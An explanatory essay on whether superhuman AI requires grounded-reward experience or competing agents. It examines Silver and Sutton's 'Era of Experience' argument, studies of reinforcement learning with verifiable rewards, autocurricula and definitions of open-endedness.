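# Does superhuman AI need competing agents, or only experience with grounded rewards?

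## What is the human-data ceiling, and which two conclusions are drawn from it?

The human-data ceiling is a supposed limit on what an artificial intelligence (AI) system can achieve if it learns only from human examples and human judgements. On this view, such a system may come to match the people it learns from but will not go far beyond them. The idea mainly concerns large language models, the programs behind chatbots and coding assistants, because they begin by imitating human writing. *Welcome to the Era of Experience* (Silver and Sutton, 2025), a short chapter for an MIT Press book, sets out the argument. Silver led the research behind AlphaGo, the program that beat the world champion at the board game Go, and Sutton is one of the founders of reinforcement learning, the method that AlphaGo made famous.

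### Learning from people and learning from results

Developers first pretrain a language model on an enormous body of human text, adjusting its internal numerical settings so that it better predicts each next word from the words before it. For instance, training raises the probability of "Paris" after "The capital of France is" because people usually wrote "Paris" there. The model is scored only on how closely it matches the human text, so a correct and original continuation that nobody wrote counts as an error. Developers usually then fine-tune the model, training it further on a smaller set of answers that experts wrote or that human raters preferred.

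Reinforcement learning works by trial and error. An agent (the program that acts) pursues a goal in an environment and adapts its behaviour to the results of its actions. A number called the reward measures how well it does. For example, a program learning an arcade game tries moves more or less at random, receives the points it scores as reward, and learns to make the high-scoring moves more often. Kahn (2026), in *Ineffable Intelligence adds six ‘cofounders’*, compares the process to operant conditioning in psychology. The chip maker NVIDIA explains that pretraining passes a fixed dataset through the system, whereas a reinforcement learner produces its data as it goes, by acting, observing, scoring and updating in a tight loop.

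Reinforcement learning can still depend entirely on human opinion. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, a common way of making chatbots more helpful, people compare a model's answers and the reward is based on their preferences. Silver and Sutton call such a rating human prejudgement because the person judges an action without seeing its consequences. A grounded reward measures those consequences. In one of their examples, an expert who reads a cake recipe and declares it promising has prejudged it, while someone who eats the cake and reports that it was tasty has measured a consequence. A grounded reward can therefore still come from a person. They make a similar point about data in a footnote to the chapter, noting that a dog learns entirely from experience and that its experience includes interacting with humans.

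In mathematics and programming, a grounded reward often comes from a verifier, a program or procedure that checks whether an answer is correct. For example, a proof checker accepts a formal proof only if every step follows from the earlier ones, regardless of what mathematicians think of the approach. AlphaProof, Google DeepMind's theorem-proving system, learned from such a checker.

Games supply grounded rewards too, because the rules determine who wins. In self-play, a model trains by interacting with copies or past versions of itself. AlphaZero, a successor to AlphaGo, learned chess, Go and the Japanese board game shogi this way, starting from only the rules (Stanciuc, 2026, *AlphaGo’s David Silver puts his superintelligence bet on Google Cloud*). In a zero-sum game, the players' rewards always add up to zero. If a win in chess counts as +1, a loss as −1 and a draw as 0, then the two players'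 rewards, r₁ and r₂, satisfy r₁ + r₂ = 0 at the end of every game.

Self-play and zero-sum rewards are different things, though people often confuse them because chess and Go programs combine them. In self-play, a model trains with copies of itself, and those copies could play a game that they win or lose together. In a zero-sum game, one agent gains when the other loses. Training counts as competition only when at least two agents adapt and their rewards are opposed in this way.

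### Why human data might impose a ceiling

Silver and Sutton make one argument about human examples and another about human raters. On examples, they grant that imitation can produce a single language model that writes poetry, solves physics problems and summarises legal documents. But a model that reproduces what people wrote acquires what people already knew, and their text doesn't contain theorems that nobody has proved or technologies that nobody has invented. They add that developers have already used, or soon will use, most of the data good enough to improve a strong model.

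These considerations are not equally important. A shortage of text would slow progress, and a new source of text would ease it, but no amount of extra text would contain the undiscovered theorem, at least not in a form that a model could simply copy. Silver and Sutton also stated in 2025 that progress from human data alone was demonstrably slowing. They give no figures for this, but the argument does not depend on it.

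Letting the model generate new ideas and asking experts to pick out the good ones doesn't solve the problem, because the model is still limited by the experts' judgment. Silver and Sutton write that such an agent "cannot discover better strategies that are underappreciated by the human rater". Suppose an agent proposes an experiment that would work but looks foolish to the expert. The expert gives it a low rating, training makes the agent less likely to propose anything similar, and nobody runs the experiment.

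A human rater could miss the value of an unusual chess move. An interview about AlphaZero in MIT Technology Review describes a game in which the program gave up four pawns in a row for the sake of its position, which the interviewee calls unthinkable by the norms of chess. A coach who scored every move on sight would probably have marked those sacrifices down. AlphaZero's reward came from the result of the game, so the sacrifices were judged by their effect on that result.

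Silver and Sutton extend the worry from single ideas to whole ways of thinking. They imagine training an agent on the thoughts and expert answers of an earlier age. Five thousand years ago it might have explained a physical problem by animism, a thousand years ago in theistic terms, and three hundred years ago by Newton's mechanics. People moved beyond each way of thinking by forming hypotheses, running experiments and revising their principles to fit the results. They argue that an agent without access to results would keep repeating whatever its human sources believed.

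Silver and Sutton state the ceiling more firmly in some parts of their chapter than in others. Near the start, they say that imitation in isolation "likely cannot" produce superhuman intelligence across many important topics. They also say that human prejudgement "usually" leads to an impenetrable ceiling. Later they drop these qualifications and say that agents trained by human-centred reinforcement learning cannot go beyond existing human knowledge. The hedged version is easier to defend. Because it covers only imitation "in isolation", it does not rule out a system that begins with human data and then learns from results, as AlphaProof did.

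Silver and Sutton propose training agents on data from their own interaction with an environment. They say the data must keep improving as the agent grows stronger, because any fixed method for making synthetic data will soon fall behind. Experience can keep improving because a more capable agent gets into situations that a weaker one never reaches. Rewards should be based on measurements, and users should help decide which ones count. A language tutor could be rewarded based on exam results, and an agent looking for stronger materials could be rewarded based on tensile strength in a simulator. Silver and Sutton also want learning to run for months or years, whereas chatbots have mostly been trained on short exchanges. A health assistant could then follow a user's sleep over a long period and learn whether its advice had worked.

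They present this partly as a return to learning by discovery, which the field had largely given up. Before language models, reinforcement learning agents such as AlphaZero found strategies that were new to human experts and changed how people play. But those agents worked on closed problems, each with one precisely defined reward, and the approach did not carry over to open-ended everyday problems. Language models brought breadth, and researchers largely set aside learning by discovery to get it. The "era of experience" of the chapter's title is meant to combine the two. A real difficulty is that the world outside games may not offer rewards clean enough for this. On this point the chapter mostly provides a list of measurable quantities, which does not settle the question.

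### From experience to competition

The argument can lead to the conclusion that superhuman AI must learn from grounded experience (the experience conclusion), and to the further conclusion that this experience must come from competing agents (the competition conclusion).

The experience conclusion is that every route to superhuman AI uses grounded experience. The competition conclusion is logically stronger, because it also requires training to pit adapting agents against one another. Anyone who accepts the competition conclusion therefore accepts the experience conclusion too. If a single agent became superhuman by submitting proofs to a checker, with no adapting opponent anywhere in its training, that would refute the competition conclusion but leave the experience conclusion intact. Refuting the experience conclusion would require a system that surpassed people while learning only from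 human examples and judgements.

A defender of competition could argue more narrowly that certain abilities, perhaps bargaining, require an opponent. That may be right, but it wouldn't show that superhuman AI in general requires one.

Competition does not guarantee grounded rewards, either. Two agents can compete for a human judge's approval. Their rewards are then opposed but still rest on human prejudgement, so the ceiling argument seems to apply to them as it would to any other human rating.

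Silver and Sutton argue only for the experience conclusion. The body of their chapter contains the word "self-play" once and never mentions opponents or competition. Their picture of scientific progress, with its hypotheses and experiments, has no adversary in it. The single mention of self-play comes in a list of past successes, where they say that reinforcement learning equalled or exceeded human performance, and the list is a mixed one:

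- The board and card games are backgammon, Go, chess, poker and Stratego, all of them contests between players.
- The video games include StarCraft II, Dota 2 and the racing game Gran Turismo, which have rivals, but also the Atari games, where a program mostly plays against fixed software that does not learn.
- The remaining entries are the manipulation of a Rubik's cube and the cooling of data centres, which have no opponent at all.

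Some entries on the list, such as cooling systems, involve no opponent, so "through self-play" does not describe the whole list. These entries are limited evidence, because "equalled or exceeded" is a loose standard and meeting it does not show that a system was superhuman. They do show that Silver and Sutton count learning without an opponent among the successes of the method they recommend.

The games on the list show at most that playing against oneself is enough to surpass people at those games. We can't tell from the record of chess programs whether an agent that designs materials needs a rival. Someone might still draw the competition conclusion from the chapter, because most of the famous cases on the list are contests. The condition that data must improve along with the agent also sounds like a description of self-play, in which every gain by the learner also produces a stronger opponent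 (researchers call the result an autocurriculum).

### Ineffable Intelligence

Silver has since founded a company on the experience conclusion. Ineffable Intelligence, based in London, raised $1.1 billion in April 2026 at a valuation of $5 billion, which Kahn describes as the largest seed investment ever in Europe. According to Stanciuc, it still had no product in June. In a joint press release with Google Cloud (2026), the company says it plans to build a "superlearner" that acquires all its knowledge from its own experience, from elementary motor skills to major intellectual discoveries, without relying on human data. It expects this system to rediscover language, science, mathematics and technology and then go beyond them. Huang and Lin, writing for the investment firm Sequoia in *Partnering with Ineffable Intelligence*, add that the system will involve no pretraining.

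Doing without human data from the outset is a bolder choice than Silver and Sutton's 2025 chapter required. They allowed that a small amount of human data might make a large amount of autonomous learning possible, and the ceiling they described applies to systems that never get past human data.

In the Google Cloud release, neither the company's description of itself nor Silver's remarks mention self-play or competition between agents. In the joint announcement with NVIDIA, Silver says that building systems that know what humans already know is the easier problem, and that building systems that discover new knowledge is harder and calls for learning from experience. That announcement does not mention opponents either. *UK backs company building breakthrough AI that can discover new knowledge*, an April 2026 UK government press release about public investment in the company, describes systems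 that interact with their environment and test ideas.

The company's hiring points a little more towards contests. In September 2026 Kahn reported that six people had joined as "cofounders", three of whom had worked with Silver on AlphaStar, the DeepMind system that beat top human players at StarCraft II. One of the three, Wojciech Czarnecki, specialised at DeepMind in settings where several agents learn to cooperate or compete, and now oversees the science team. The company could certainly build competitive training, but a team's past work is weak evidence of its present method. The Fast AI Jobs listing *Member of Technical Staff, Simulated Universes* (2026) suggests that simulated worlds are part of the plan, but doesn't indicate whether they contain rivals.

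Sutton is pursuing the experience conclusion at a different company, Oak Lab. He founded it with a former student to build agents that learn continuously from their own experience, according to Sequoia's podcast page *Rich Sutton and Khurram Javed*. Sutton and Javed hold that the world is far more complex than any agent or simulator, so an agent has to keep updating its approximations. Silver and Sutton agree that AI needs experience, but the job title containing "simulated universes" suggests they may disagree about how much of it a simulator can provide.

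## Which premises make learning from experience necessary?

Silver and Sutton do not set out their case for the experience conclusion as a formal argument, but a reader can rebuild it from five premises:

1. A system that learns only from human examples cannot acquire knowledge that no example contains.
2. A system that learns from human prejudgement cannot acquire strategies that its raters undervalue.
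3. A fixed stock of tasks, or a fixed procedure for producing them, soon has nothing left to teach a learner that keeps improving.
4. Superhuman AI has to get past all three of these limits.
5. Only experience with grounded rewards gets a learner past them.

Therefore, superhuman AI needs experience with grounded rewards.

Premises 1 to 3 describe separate limits that people often confuse. A limit on examples means that no one has written the answer. A limit on judges means that no one would recognise the answer if they saw it. A limit on tasks means that the learner has run out of problems.

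A system can face one of these problems without the others. Perhaps nobody has ever written down the prime factors of some enormous number, but anyone with a computer can check two proposed factors by multiplying them, so the system lacks examples but has a reliable way to judge answers. Chess has many recorded games, but a coach who marks down a sound pawn sacrifice is still a poor judge. A student who has solved every exercise in a textbook learns little from solving them again, even with a perfect answer key.

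The limits on examples, judges and tasks also have different remedies. Trial and error addresses the limit on examples, because an agent can try things that nobody has written. Grounded rewards address the limit on judges. Neither provides new tasks, and an agent that has already proved every theorem on its list can't learn more from even a flawless proof checker. Silver and Sutton therefore also require that training data keep improving as the agent improves.

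They support premise 5 least. They write that improving data "can be achieved" through experience, which leaves open whether there are other ways. They are firmer about rewards, calling grounded ones necessary for ideas that go far beyond existing human knowledge. Anyone defending the argument therefore has to address the alternatives to experience, most obviously an imitator that outperforms its teachers.

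### Can an imitator beat every expert it learned from?

A model trained only to imitate people can outperform them, at least in chess. In *Transcendence*, Zhang, Zhu and colleagues (2024) trained small networks of the kind used in language models on game records from the website Lichess, using only games by players below a chosen rating (1000, 1300 or 1500). Each network learned to predict the next character of the record. It never saw a board or the rules, and earned no reward for winning. The networks that learned from players rated up to 1000 and up to 1300 both reached a rating of about 1500, well above anyone in their data.

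The gain came from averaging out individual errors. A network that imitates many players learns how often they choose each move in a given position. Suppose 40% of players find the best move and the rest split evenly among six different blunders. A network that picks moves in those proportions finds the best move 40% of the time, and Zhang and colleagues prove that, in their setting, such a network never outscores the best player it imitates. But a developer can make the network favour its most probable choice more strongly by lowering a setting called the sampling temperature. Near zero, the network almost always plays the most popular move, which amounts to a vote among the players. In the experiment, lowering the temperature raised the share of moves that matched a strong chess engine's first choice from about 23% to 30%. Much of the benefit came from a few positions where a blunder would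 have done serious damage.

Like a vote, a low temperature favors moves that are already popular, so if hardly anyone considers the best move, the network becomes even less likely to play it. The network that learned from players rated up to 1500 failed to beat them. Zhang and colleagues suggest that these players' games were less varied, leaving fewer idiosyncratic errors to cancel. A rating of 1500 is also modest, slightly below the engine's weakest setting in their tests. They state that their result is not evidence that a model can produce solutions that a human expert could not.

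*A Taxonomy of Transcendence* (2025) describes two routes besides averaging: a model can draw on whichever expert is strong in each subject, and it can combine knowledge that different experts hold. The paper leaves out "skill discovery", in which a model finds something that none of its sources had.

Given these results, premise 1 needs to be narrowed, or at least read more narrowly than it usually is. An imitator can surpass every individual it learned from, and a model that knows law as well as lawyers and medicine as well as doctors is already superhuman in breadth. Combining knowledge could take it further, because some discoveries consist of joining two known facts that nobody had connected. The premise still holds for abilities that the sources lack both individually and in combination. It is hard to say how much of science requires such abilities, and Silver and Sutton don't estimate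 it.

### Does reinforcement learning add ability or bring it out?

The argument also needs experience to succeed where imitation fails. We can test this on language models, because developers now routinely train them using reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts a problem several times, a verifier scores each attempt 1 or 0, and training makes the successful attempts more likely. If this only makes the model more reliable at what it learned in pretraining, grounded rewards have not taken it past the limit on examples.

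Yue, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, tested this with a measure called pass@k, which counts a problem as solved if any of k attempts is correct. If a model's solve rate on a problem (the fraction of attempts that succeed) is s, then

pass@k = 1 − (1 − s)^k.

A model with a 1% chance of solving a problem in one attempt has a 92% chance of solving it at least once in 256 attempts. So pass@1 measures reliability, while pass@256 roughly measures what the model can solve at all. If the base model, before reinforcement learning, matches the trained model when both are given many attempts, then training has mostly made existing solutions more likely.

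Yue and colleagues found this pattern. Over 450 training steps on a set of competition mathematics problems, a seven-billion-parameter model's pass@1 rose from 9.9% to 42.5%, while its pass@256 fell from 67.2% to 64.3%. On the 30 problems of a 2024 mathematics competition, the base model solved 23 given enough attempts and the trained model solved 19, all of which the base model had also solved. The researchers read the base model's rare successes on hard problems and found that most contained at least one valid line of reasoning, so lucky guessing does not explain the result. By contrast, distillation, in which a model trains on solutions written by a stronger one, raised pass@k at every k.

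They blame the way current training explores, and do not conclude that learning from experience is a dead end. A language model has so many possible outputs that it relies on pretraining to guide its attempts, and attempts that stray far from what pretraining suggests are mostly nonsense and earn no reward. They suggest longer interaction with an environment as a remedy, citing Silver and Sutton.

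#### Training for longer

Other researchers replied that Yue and colleagues had studied training runs that were too short or problems that were too familiar. According to the survey *Scaling Large Reasoning Models beyond Human Supervision* (2026), the ProRL project trained its model for much longer and extended what it could solve on some difficult coding and unfamiliar tasks, but reached a plateau on others.

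Sun, Cao and colleagues (2025) provide a cleaner case in *RL Grokking Recipe*. They adapted a 2010 puzzle game about sorting robots into a programming language they invented, so the puzzles could not have appeared in any model's pretraining data. On one family of puzzles, a four-billion-parameter model solved none in 128 attempts. Ordinary training did not help because every attempt failed. A common training method scores each attempt by how far its reward is above or below the group's average. If two attempts in eight earn a reward of 1 and the rest earn 0, the average is 0.25, so training pushes the model towards those two and away from the other six. If all eight fail, every attempt equals the average and the model learns nothing.

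Sun and colleagues got around this by first giving partial credit for each test case that a program passed, then switching back to all-or-nothing rewards. For about 450 steps the model still solved fewer than 1% of the puzzles. Then its success rate rose sharply, and it eventually solved the whole family of puzzles. In a separate set of tasks, their models did much worse on variants that called for an unconventional solution. In *OMEGA* (2025), a set of mathematics tests, reinforcement learning similarly helped on familiar kinds of problem but left accuracy near zero in most cases that required a new strategy.

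#### The findings of 2026

Some newer work questions what a falling pass@256 means. *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining* (2026) follows individual problems through training and finds that the model learns to solve some it could not solve before but loses the ability to solve a larger number, so the total hides the gains. Nguyen, Nguyen and colleagues (2026), in *On the Primacy Bias in RLVR Training*, attribute the losses to forgetting. They find that hard problems do the most to extend what a model can solve, but long training on them makes it worse at easy ones. In a subject the model already knows well, those losses can outweigh the gains. *When Pass@k Crossovers Are Real* (2026) shows that the measurement can also mislead, because whether a base model appears to overtake its trained version can depend on the maximum answer length allowed for each.

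Bansal, Mohri and colleagues (2026), in *RL Excursions during Pre-Training*, trace the problem to a different step, fine-tuning on worked solutions before reinforcement learning. They pretrained a one-billion-parameter model and applied reinforcement learning directly to unfinished versions of it. Both pass@1 and pass@32 improved on school-level mathematics. Reinforcement learning raised pass@1 but lowered pass@32 only when they fine-tuned the model first. Fine-tuning can't be the whole explanation, because Yue and colleagues also skipped it in their main mathematics experiments, and the base model still overtook the one trained with reinforcement learning, often at values of k well above 32.

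*AuXSpec* (2026) provides a counterexample from the other side, a 27-billion-parameter model that writes formal specifications of what a program should do. Its developers fine-tuned it before reinforcement learning, the order that Bansal and colleagues found harmful, yet reinforcement learning still widened the range of problems it could solve. With 256 attempts, it solved 96.3% of the test problems, compared with 85.7% for the fine-tuned version it started from. In those attempts, it solved 33 problems that the fine-tuned version did not, and missed one that the fine-tuned version solved. The original pretrained model, which the comparison leaves out, might have solved some of the 33. Even so, the comparison doesn't show the loss in pass@k that, according to the theoretical paper *There Is No Free Lunch in RLVR* (2026), comes with every gain in pass@1.

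In *Primitives and Paths*, the most useful attempt to reconcile all this, Qu (2026) argues that the answer depends on what the base model can already do. Qu taught small models two operations on strings of five digits: moving the first digit to the end, and adding three to the first digit. Qu then tested them on sequences that mixed the two operations. Three models performed each operation almost perfectly in isolation but never got a mixed test sequence right before reinforcement learning. After reinforcement learning, two were still at zero, while the third solved 48% on a single attempt. Before this training, the third model had solved six of 2,000 practice problems at least once in 64 attempts, and those few successes were apparently enough for it to start learning. One of the two models that had stayed at zero also improved after Qu showed it 100 worked examples of mixed sequences, rising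 from 6% to 45% with reinforcement learning.

*Select and Improve* (2026) reports a similar result for chains of algebra problems. Reinforcement learning extended a model's skill at combining steps after a few examples had introduced it, but did not create the skill without them. That conflicts with an earlier experiment in which a model learned to combine two functions it had only practised separately. Qu's third model may reconcile the two results, because a tiny rate of accidental success is easy to miss and may decide the outcome.

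Reinforcement learning has taught models to do things they previously couldn't do in any realistic number of attempts, provided that they sometimes succeeded during training or could earn partial credit. It has not done so when every attempt failed and the only feedback was that the attempt had failed. The experiments used fairly small models, with roughly 1 to 32 billion parameters, so they are better evidence of how reinforcement learning works than of how far the strongest systems can go.

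The objection that a solution was "already in the base model" loses force when training makes a practically unreachable solution reachable, as it did in some of these experiments. Yue and colleagues concede that random text would eventually contain the right answer, given an astronomical number of attempts. A program that plays random legal moves could likewise produce a brilliant game of chess, but nobody would say that AlphaZero already had its openings before training.

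### Does the argument forbid human data?

Learning from experience can start with human data. AlphaProof, one of Silver and Sutton's main examples, began with around a hundred thousand human-written formal proofs. It then generated about a hundred million more by working with a proof system, so people had written only about one proof in a thousand. The experiments with small models suggest why those initial proofs matter, since a few examples can produce the first successes that reinforcement learning builds on. Anyone who wants to start without human data, as Ineffable Intelligence does, has to get those first successes some other way, perhaps from partial rewards or very simple early tasks.

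People can also stay involved throughout training, as the cake-eater does by reporting a consequence. Silver and Sutton sketch how users could also help shape the reward itself. If a user asks to get fitter, for example, a neural network could turn that request into a reward that combines heart rate, sleep and steps. The agent would learn from those measurements, while the user's reports of satisfaction would adjust how the network combines them.

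The limit on judges still partly applies under this arrangement. People are better at judging whether their headache has gone than whether a research programme is going well, and a user who is dissatisfied with a sound but puzzling result could push the reward in the wrong direction. *Experience Is More Than Reward*, a blog post of August 2026, also points out that Silver and Sutton never explain which measurements should count, or which should take priority when two conflict.

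The same post argues for a broader notion of experience. A failed test shows a programmer that something is wrong, an error message may show where, and a colleague may explain why. All of this can reach an agent while it works, so the post distinguishes continuing interaction from a fixed dataset and counts human explanation as interaction. Sutton's own definition also allows this. In a lecture covered by the National University of Singapore's article *Experience beats knowledge* (2025), he described experience as simply the data one gets from interacting with the world. But a colleague can only explain what she understands. Conversation with people may greatly speed up an agent's learning, but the agent still needs grounded rewards where everyone it talks to is mistaken.

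### Why the supply of problems has to move

Of the five premises, the one about tasks constrains training the most. Silver and Sutton write that "any static procedure for synthetically generating data will quickly become outstripped". They give no proof, but the arithmetic of group scoring supports a version of this claim. With rewards of 1 and 0, the variance of the rewards on a task is s(1 − s), where s is again the solve rate. The variance is largest when the model succeeds half the time, and falls to zero when every attempt fails (s = 0) or every attempt succeeds (s = 1). As the model improves, more of the tasks on a fixed list reach s = 1, and it learns nothing more from them or from the tasks that stay at s = 0. Learning therefore continues only if the model keeps getting new tasks that it solves some of the time.

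Cai, Fang and colleagues (2026), in *Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs*, built a supply of this kind. In each of three rounds, they gave the model up to 256 attempts at every problem and sorted the problems by how many attempts it needed. A teacher then provided worked solutions for 20 problems near the limit of the model's ability. Next, the model trained by reinforcement learning on a range of problems chosen to suit its current level, and the following round began with fresh measurements. Across five models, pass@256 rose by an average of 9.8 percentage points over the base models, while ordinary reinforcement learning lowered it by half a point. The gain is hard to interpret because learning from a stronger model's solutions can be enough to extend the range of problems a model can solve. The problems also came from a fixed collection, so a strong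 enough learner would still run out of problems to learn from.

Another approach combines old problems into harder ones. *Composition-RL* (2026) links two problems so that solving the second requires the answer to the first, and a verifier can still check the final answer. After training on linked pairs, a four-billion-parameter model reached 69% accuracy on chains of three problems, compared with 40% after training on the original problems alone. A developer could keep lengthening the chains indefinitely.

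That possibility shows that "static" is ambiguous. The premise is close to obvious if a static procedure is one whose tasks never get harder, but doubtful if it is any procedure that follows a fixed rule. "Add another link whenever the learner succeeds" is a fixed rule, and it never runs out of harder tasks. Those tasks might still stop teaching the learner anything new. Park, Kaur and Arora (2025), in *How Does RL Post-training Induce Skill Composition?*, warn that people often confuse learning to combine skills in new ways with handling longer problems. A chain of a thousand school exercises, for example, is long but contains no new mathematics. The premise is therefore best read as requiring problems that advance in content as well as length as the learner improves.

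Such problems could come from an opponent that improves along with the learner, a teacher who picks the next exercise, a program that builds new problems, or a science whose answers raise further questions. Silver and Sutton's premise requires the source to change, but it doesn't mention an opponent.

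## Which further premises would make competition necessary?

An opponent is only one possible source of new problems, so anyone arguing that competition is necessary has to explain why the other sources are inadequate. The best support for that argument comes from research on multi-agent learning, in which several programs learn in one environment and affect each other's results. Competition would be *sufficient* if it could take a system past human ability by itself, *helpful* if it made reaching that level faster or more likely, and *necessary* if nothing else could replace it. Most of the evidence concerns whether competition is sufficient or helpful, but people often read it as evidence that competition is necessary.

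### From solitaire to Go

*Autocurricula and the Emergence of Innovation from Social Interaction* (Leibo, Hughes and colleagues, 2019), a manifesto from DeepMind, begins with a one-player board game. On a grid of 19 by 19 points, the player tries to surround as much territory as possible with black stones. The best plan is to place 72 stones around the whole edge, which encloses the other 289 points. A program can find this plan by trial and error, but then it has nothing left to learn, however long it plays.

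If a second player places a white stone after each black one, the white stones block black's expansion and the game becomes Go, which has occupied people for thousands of years. The board is the same size, so nearly all the extra difficulty comes from the other player.

Leibo and his colleagues thought that much AI research still focused on lone learners. They define intelligence as the ability to adapt to a diverse set of complex environments. On that definition, a lone learner can become more intelligent only if somebody keeps supplying new environments. In 2019 researchers mostly built these by hand, including virtual mazes, rough landscapes to forage in and tests borrowed from psychology laboratories. Leibo and his colleagues compare this work to designing video games and call the resulting bottleneck the "problem problem". It is the same limit on tasks described in premise 3.

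Leibo and his co-authors propose that, although no one wrote tasks for evolution, tasks still arose because every species is part of other species' environment. For instance, early photosynthesising organisms released most of the oxygen in the atmosphere, and many later organisms evolved to depend on it.

### How an autocurriculum works

In an autocurriculum, each learner's progress changes the problem the others face. Leibo and colleagues distinguish a strategy, such as "ambush the opponent", from its implementation, the long sequence of small movements that carries it out. A learner has to work out both. In a simulated maze, for example, a program that chases might earn +1 for a catch and −1 for an escape, while a program that runs away earns the reverse.

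1. The runner begins by fleeing in a straight line. The chaser learns to sprint and catches it nine times in ten.
2. Fleeing in a straight line now earns the runner very little, so trial and error pushes it towards something better, such as dodging behind walls.
3. Sprinting now catches the runner only twice in ten games. The chaser sprints as well as ever, but sprinting pays less than it did, and cutting off exits, which used to be pointless, has become worth learning.
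4. Once the chaser can cut off exits, dodging stops working, and the runner has a new problem.

The manifesto calls this kind of change, in how much reward one way of acting brings compared with others, a "challenge". A reinforcement learner usually has to divide its time between exploiting what already works and exploring what might work better. Here each program only tries to win, but it ends up exploring new behaviour because the other program keeps making its old habits ineffective. The manifesto calls this "exploration by exploitation".

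An opponent that learns at the same pace also keeps the difficulty about right. In *A social path to human-like artificial intelligence* (2024), Duéñez-Guzmán, Sadedin and colleagues, including Leibo, point out that a beginner who trained only against a grandmaster would never win and so never receive a useful reward. A program playing a copy of itself wins about half the time, and its rewards vary most at that win rate. It therefore doesn't need a teacher to measure its level or choose the next exercise.

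This considerable advantage explains why competition appeals to people who accept premise 3. The manifesto also describes a training method in which successful groups of agents grow, crowding one another and forcing the agents to look for new ways to live. It reports that the method escaped poor solutions where the best single-agent methods of the time got stuck. Competition was therefore helpful in those environments, though other single-agent methods might also have escaped those solutions.

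### What open-endedness adds

The manifesto explains how a stream of problems might arise but gives no test of whether those problems remain worthwhile. Edward Hughes, its second author, later helped write such a test. *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (Hughes, Dennis and colleagues, 2024) calls a system open-ended if what it produces stays both novel and learnable to a given observer.

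Suppose a system produces a sequence of designs for aircraft, and an engineer tries to predict each one from those before it. Write ℓ(t, T) for the engineer's error in predicting design number T after studying only the first t designs, and E for the average over chance. The system is novel if

for every t and every T > t, there is some T′ > T such that E[ℓ(t, T′)] > E[ℓ(t, T)].

In words, if the engineer stops studying at any point, a design that is harder to predict will always come along later. The system is learnable if

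for every T and all t < t′ < T, E[ℓ(t′, T)] < E[ℓ(t, T)].

So an engineer who has studied more of the earlier designs always predicts a given later design better. Novelty and learnability are in tension, and random noise shows why both conditions are needed. A television showing static may surprise viewers at first, but once they have learned how the static behaves on average, no later picture is harder to predict than the last, so the novelty condition fails. If someone keeps switching the set to an arbitrary new kind of noise, the surprises continue, but the earlier kinds don't help viewers predict the next one, so learnability fails.

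Whether a system is open-ended also depends on the observer. A mouse could learn nothing from the aircraft designs, and an alien who already knew far more about flight would find nothing new in them. Hughes and colleagues also allow for time limits, so a system can be open-ended for a month, for example, but not for a year. A person who reads Wikipedia in order of difficulty might find it open-ended until their memory fills up. After that, they might forget what a derivative is and find the article on the chain rule harder to follow.

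Hughes and his co-authors call open-endedness essential partly because of what "superhuman" means. Human societies gain knowledge and technology through invention that has no fixed end, and a superhuman system would by definition outdo every person on a wide range of tasks, so they infer that it must be open-ended too. This inference seems too quick, because a system that beat everyone at ten thousand fixed tasks and then stopped changing would be superhuman on that definition, yet a sufficiently patient observer would eventually find nothing new in it. The inference works if the tasks include making discoveries without end, but that assumes much of what it is meant to prove.

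Their practical argument is better. Today's foundation models (models trained on broad collections of data, including language models) mostly learn from fixed datasets. An observer who had learned everything in such a dataset would find nothing new in the model's output. Hughes and colleagues don't rule out a dataset that could teach a model to keep discovering things, but they think it unlikely that anyone could collect one efficiently, because people seldom record how ideas develop, including the failed attempts. They expect the fastest route to a model that keeps discovering things to resemble the scientific method. This supports the conclusion that superhuman AI needs experience, but it doesn't show that competing agents are necessary.

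The definition has no place for a rival either. It concerns only the sequence of things that a system produces, so any process that produces the right kind of sequence will do. That is why the paper can sketch four overlapping routes and say that others exist:

- Reinforcement learning, in which an agent may set its own goals or learn alongside other agents that keep changing the best strategy.
- Self-improvement, in which a model tests and revises its own work with the help of tools such as search engines and code interpreters.
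- Task generation, in which a program adapts the difficulty of tasks to the learner, or a learned simulator creates new worlds for it.
- Evolutionary search, in which a language model proposes variations on existing programs or texts and the system keeps the promising ones.

Hughes and his co-authors devote one paragraph, under the first route, to learning among other agents. They treat AlphaGo as a clear case of open-endedness, but add that self-play of that kind cannot by itself lead to science that combines insights from distant fields. They regard competition as sufficient for one narrow kind of superhuman skill and perhaps helpful for broader kinds. The word "essential" in their title describes open-endedness, not opponents.

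### The three extra premises

The competition conclusion needs premises 1 to 5 and at least three more:

6. A lone learner exhausts any fixed environment before it surpasses people.
7. No source except rival agents can supply enough fresh problems to make up for this.
8. Rivalry keeps supplying fresh problems, without stalling or going round in circles.

Therefore, superhuman AI needs competing agents.

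Leibo and colleagues say only that a research programme confined to individual abilities such as attention, memory and planning is "likely incomplete". That is much weaker than the claim that competition is necessary, which would require something like the following premises.

Strictly speaking, premises 6 and 7 are enough to make rivals necessary without premise 8. If rivalry alone also failed, superhuman AI would either need rivalry plus something else or be impossible. In practice, the defender still needs premise 8, because if rivalry works only with the help of something else, that other thing might have worked without rivalry.

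### Do fixed environments run out?

A player almost immediately has nothing left to learn from the solitaire board. We can't tell from this one example whether that is because the player is alone or because the game is simple.

Mathematics suggests that the solitaire player runs out of things to learn because the game is easy, not because it is fixed. The axioms of arithmetic and the rules for checking a proof never change, and a single program can work with them in isolation. Yet Alonzo Church proved in 1936 that no program can decide, for every statement of arithmetic, whether the standard axioms prove it. So no learner could ever finish the subject the way the solitaire player finishes the board. A fixed environment can hold an unlimited supply of problems, some beyond anyone's present ability.

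Go, however, is finite. Perfect play exists in principle, and two perfect players would be in the same position as the solitaire player who has filled the edge. The second player makes the game vastly harder but not endless. Premise 6 depends on whether an environment can let a learner surpass human ability. Go is large enough for that, and some one-player environments may be too.

The physical world is probably the largest such environment. Sutton and Javed's big world hypothesis is that the world exceeds any agent's capacity. An agent that can't store the right action for every situation it might meet always has more to learn, so it never reaches the solitaire player's position.

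Other agents may be part of what makes the world big, but how often a learning agent meets rivals depends on its work. Markets, armies and computer criminals all adapt to what others do. Predicting earthquakes and designing batteries are also problems far larger than the program working on them, but the rocks and chemicals involved are not adapting opponents. Even if an agent occasionally met rivals, that would not show that it had learned what mattered from them.

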